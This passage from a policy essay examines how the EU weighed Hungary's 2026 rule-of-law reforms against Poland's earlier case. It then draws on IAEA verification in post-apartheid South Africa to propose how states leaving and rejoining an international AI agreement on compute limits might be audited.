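Péter Magyar had the two-thirds majority that Tusk lacked. He took office on 9 May 2026, and four days later his government let the six-year state of emergency expire. In June parliament strengthened the anti-corruption authority, changed the rules for the media regulator and began phasing out the trusts that ran many universities. It also abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's government had created to investigate people and groups it suspected of serving foreign interests. On 10 July the Commission confirmed that Hungary would join the European Public Prosecutor's Office.

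Three days later parliament passed the 17th amendment to the constitution. Wahl lists its main provisions, which include these:

- It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok immediately.
- It brought back an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended four judges' terms on 1 September.
- It changed how the leaders of the judiciary gain and lose their posts.
- It limited members of parliament to twelve years in office.
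- It reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority.

In August parliament elected András Baka to replace Sulyok. Baka had earlier lost an office in much the same way as Sulyok. He was president of Hungary's supreme court until Orbán's government used its own constitutional overhaul to end his term three and a half years early, at the start of 2012. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that this had violated his rights.

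The recovery fund's deadline of 31 August left the government less than four months to meet its conditions. On that day the minister in charge, Dávid Vitézy, announced that Hungary had met them all and had adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation in the process (Xinhua, *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds*, 2026). In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she was unlocking €4.2 billion of cohesion money because Hungary had "strengthened rule of law" (Euronews, *Von der Leyen says Hungary 'strengthened rule of law'*, 2026). The EU lifted the suspension three weeks later (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). About €2.2 billion of the cohesion money on offer in May remains, and it is unclear how much of that Hungary has since received.

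The larger sum was still pending in early December. Hungary had asked for €10 billion of recovery money on 30 September, and by 24 November the Commission had found that it met 126 of 127 milestones and targets, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). The unmet requirement was a report on how well the country's tax rules work. A committee of finance officials then had four weeks to give its opinion, and the fund must make its last payments by 31 December.

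The Article 7 case has moved more slowly. Ministers heard from the new government in May and June and left the case open. In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end Article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament would visit Hungary in October and probably decide early in 2027 whether to end the procedure. By 7 December the Socialist group was demanding further democratic reforms before closing the case. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) adds that the question had become tied to talks over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, when the party groups redistribute its senior posts.

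| | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | December 2023 | May 2026 |
| Could the new majority amend the constitution alone? | No | Yes |
| What the Commission relied on when it released money | A plan, and partial reforms by the old government | New laws, most of them only months old |
| Money | All €137 billion unblocked in 2024 | €4.2 billion unblocked in October 2026, about €10 billion awaiting final approval |
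| Article 7 case | Closed in May 2024 | Open in December 2026 |

### Laws on paper or laws in use

The law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele argued in May 2026 that the EU should release money to Hungary only once "laws are on the books that are actually being applied". According to Wahl's summary of their article, they thought the Commission had moved too quickly in Poland. A week later, Gábor Spuller, a legal adviser, argued that the Commission should check whether Hungary was rebuilding independent institutions on open and accountable foundations, as well as whether violations had stopped.

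The European People's Party, to which Magyar's Tisza party belongs, wanted to move faster. EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* argues that the country is no longer breaching the EU's core values, so a procedure over past violations should end. There is also a practical argument for rewarding a reforming government early. Magyar had promised voters the EU's money, and a government that cannot deliver it may lose the next election to the party responsible for the violations. Maurice takes this risk seriously and proposes a middle course, in which the EU publishes its criteria in advance and pays in stages as it confirms each reform.

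Poland's experience supports Morijn and Scheppele, though not decisively. The Commission gave up its leverage before the courts were independent, but withholding the money probably would not have swayed President Duda. Early in 2023 he had held up the bill meant to unlock the funds, although his own allies in government wanted it. He had even less reason to help Tusk. Keeping all the funds frozen might have punished a government that was trying to comply, but paying in stages would at least have left the EU some money to withhold later.

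In Hungary the calendar made their standard almost impossible to meet. Parliament passed most of the laws between June and August, and the recovery money expires in December, so nobody could have watched those laws at work for more than about six months. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), published in July, shows how the Commission dealt with this. It counted its recommendation on officials' declarations of assets as "fully implemented" because parliament had adopted a new law the month before. It also found no progress towards a solid record of prosecuting high-level corruption, since the changes to the anti-corruption system had not yet taken effect. (The same report says that only 31 percent of Hungarians rated their courts' independence as good, down from 38 percent, but the survey probably took place before the election.)

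The Commission therefore asked more of Hungary than of Poland, though less than Morijn and Scheppele wanted. It is hard to judge how much more. Hungary's original recovery plan had 368 milestones and targets, and the payment request covered 127, so the revised plan was evidently much shorter.

How much evidence the EU needs that a reform works in practice should depend on the reform. It makes sense to reward a state quickly for joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, because joining gives outside prosecutors power over fraud with EU money, even if the government later turns against them. A law promising independent judges proves little until a judge has ruled against the government and kept the post. In December 2023, the EU made the mistake of rewarding Hungary's judicial reforms before seeing whether they worked in practice.

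### Favouritism and a majority without checks

Conservative critics see party politics behind these moves. The European Conservative's *Brussels’ Double Standards Exposed as It Prepares To Drop Hungary Case* points out that Manfred Weber, who leads the European People's Party, was ready to end the Article 7 procedure within weeks of the election, based on the new government's "commitment" to European values. Tusk and von der Leyen belong to the same party family. Maurice, who has no sympathy for Orbán's government, reports that critics of the Polish decision raised the same objection, because von der Leyen had signalled her intention to release the funds before the 2023 election took place.

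The charge has some substance, but ideology does not explain the pattern very well. The European People's Party also shielded Orbán for years while Fidesz was a member. Even a friendly government in Budapest did not get everything it wanted. It had to pass the laws before it received the money, the Article 7 case is still open, and the daily asylum fine continues because Hungary has not yet satisfied the Court's judgment. The Socialists may be right that more reforms should come first, but since they are also bargaining over posts, outsiders can't easily tell how much of their caution is about Hungary.

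The other conservative objection is that Magyar is removing checks on his own power. *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* (McCarthy, 2026), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, argues that the EU never asked Hungary to remove its president, retire constitutional judges or limit how long MPs can serve. President Sulyok's term would have run until 2029. Magyar had said that parliament would impeach Sulyok if he refused to sign the amendment, which suggests to McCarthy that there was another way to remove him. Sulyok signed, but warned of a "negative precedent".

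McCarthy is right about what the EU had asked for, but his test of a good institution is odd. He wants to keep these office-holders because they would help Hungary refuse EU demands on migration and family policy, which is a reason to value their loyalties rather than their independence. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026), written with other civil society groups, raises a similar worry without that premise. The groups welcomed many of the new government's promises but warned in June that democratic government "cannot rely solely on the self-restraint of the political majority". Individual members of parliament had already introduced several important bills without public consultation, and the groups did not accept lack of time as an excuse.

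Some parts of the amendment are easier to defend than others. The new rule letting judges start the removal of a supreme court president is fairly easy to defend, because the decision doesn't begin with the government. Hungary has had a general age limit of 70 before, although applying it to sitting judges is uncomfortably close to what Orbán did in 2012. Ending one named president's term by constitutional amendment is the hardest to justify, since any future two-thirds majority can do the same to Baka. Yet Tusk left such people in place and could not carry out his plan. The EU has not said whether it prefers that a returning government remove them or leave them in place, and such a government would benefit from knowing before it starts.

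### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's bomb programme

Most of what Hungary and Poland did wrong was in their published laws. A state returning to an AI agreement might have secretly trained forbidden models under its previous government, so the other members would also need to find out what it had done. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, did something like this in South Africa.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and began a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990, and the country dismantled the bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. IAEA inspectors began checking its declared stock of nuclear material that November, but de Klerk did not admit the bombs had existed until March 1993. The agency then added weapons experts to its team.

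The inspectors had to establish that no highly enriched uranium was missing. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a product rich in the isotope uranium-235 and a waste that contains less of it. No uranium-235 disappears on the way, so inspectors can calculate how much product the plant should have made:

P = F × (f − w) ÷ (p − w)

F is the weight of natural uranium fed in, and f, w and p are the shares of uranium-235 in the natural uranium, the waste and the product. Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 0.711 percent uranium-235 and made a product containing 90 percent. If the waste contained 0.45 percent, the plant made about 291 kilograms of product. If the waste contained 0.40 percent, it made about 347 kilograms. The 56-kilogram difference is roughly what South Africa used in one bomb, so a small error in the estimate of the waste's uranium-235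 content could hide enough uranium for a weapon.

The inspectors went through years of the plant's operating records, measured the remaining material and questioned people who had worked on the programme. Their first calculations left a discrepancy, which further analysis reduced. They also traced the uranium from the bombs back into storage and watched South Africa disable its underground test shafts in the Kalahari. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme survived.

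This took nearly two years, even though the government wanted to be believed and had promised access to any place at any time, within reason. The government had destroyed most of the weapons designs before it admitted to the programme, which helped keep them from spreading but left the inspectors with less evidence about the past.

### What a returning AI state could prove

Inspectors could copy part of this method. They could calculate how many operations a country's declared chips could have performed while it was outside the regime, then compare the total with the jobs its data centres recorded. The records would need to be extremely accurate, because even a small gap could hide a prohibited training run. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If 1 percent of those were unexplained, that would be enough for a training run above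 the cap of 10²⁴ operations in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

Computing also leaves no waste to measure afterwards. Inspectors would have to rely on electricity bills, delivery records, what staff remembered and any logs the owners had kept. An agreement should require members to store tamper-resistant logs from the first day, with copies abroad. A government that stopped sharing the agreement's goals could stop keeping logs, but inspectors would at least know from the gap which months to examine.

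Finding out what happened is only half of the problem, because some violations can't be reversed.

| What the state did | Can it undo this? | What inspectors could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened its testing body | Yes, over time | Whether the body now publishes results its government dislikes |
| Released an untested model on its own servers | Mostly, by withdrawing and testing it | That the service has stopped, but not that nobody copied the weights |
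| Built undeclared data centres | Yes, by closing them or opening them to inspection | The chips they find, by serial number |
| Trained a forbidden model and kept it secret | Only in part | That known copies are gone, but not that none remain |
| Published a model's weights | No | Which version is in circulation |
| Published new training methods | No | What others can now do with them |

The bombs' uranium was heavy and rare, and it could be accounted for by weight. The model weights of DeepSeek's leading system of late 2024 take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A government could order every copy destroyed and sincerely but wrongly believe that none remained, because a company, an army unit or a single engineer had kept one. As Tusk's difficulties show, a new government doesn't control everyone its predecessor appointed. Published methods are an even harder problem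 because there is nothing to destroy, so the members would have to lower their limits to allow for what developers everywhere had learned.

A returning state also brings back any advantage it gained while outside the regime. If it can leave, train a stronger model and rejoin on the old terms, the other members will notice that they could benefit from leaving too. But harsh terms give the new government good reason to hide what it finds in its predecessor's files. A sensible compromise would be to forgive everything the state declares within a fixed period, punish any undeclared violations that inspectors discover afterwards, and place any forbidden model it admits to under joint control. South Africa's government was able to be candid about its nuclear bombs partly because it had already given them up and faced no punishment for having built them.

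The other states could then restore benefits in order of how easily they can be withdrawn again, starting with access to cloud computing. Chip deliveries should wait until the testing body has a record of independent work, and shared model weights should come last, if at all. None of these benefits should expire on a date that forces the other states to decide before the evidence exists, as Hungary's recovery money did.

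The IAEA's role in South Africa is a better model for judging readmission than the European Parliament's role in Hungary. A technical body can report whether the state's logs are consistent and its testers are working freely, using criteria that the members agreed before any state left. The members would still make the political decision, but they would have to explain publicly any departure from the report.

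They might well ignore such a report if the returning state were the United States. When it rejoined the Paris climate agreement in February 2021, it only had to give 30 days' notice, and nobody asked for proof that its policies would last. It has since left again. The members of an AI agreement would be just as eager to bring American chips and models back under the rules, and few would want to wait for an audit. They could more easily insist on one if the agreement had required it of every returning member from the start, before anyone knew which state would return.
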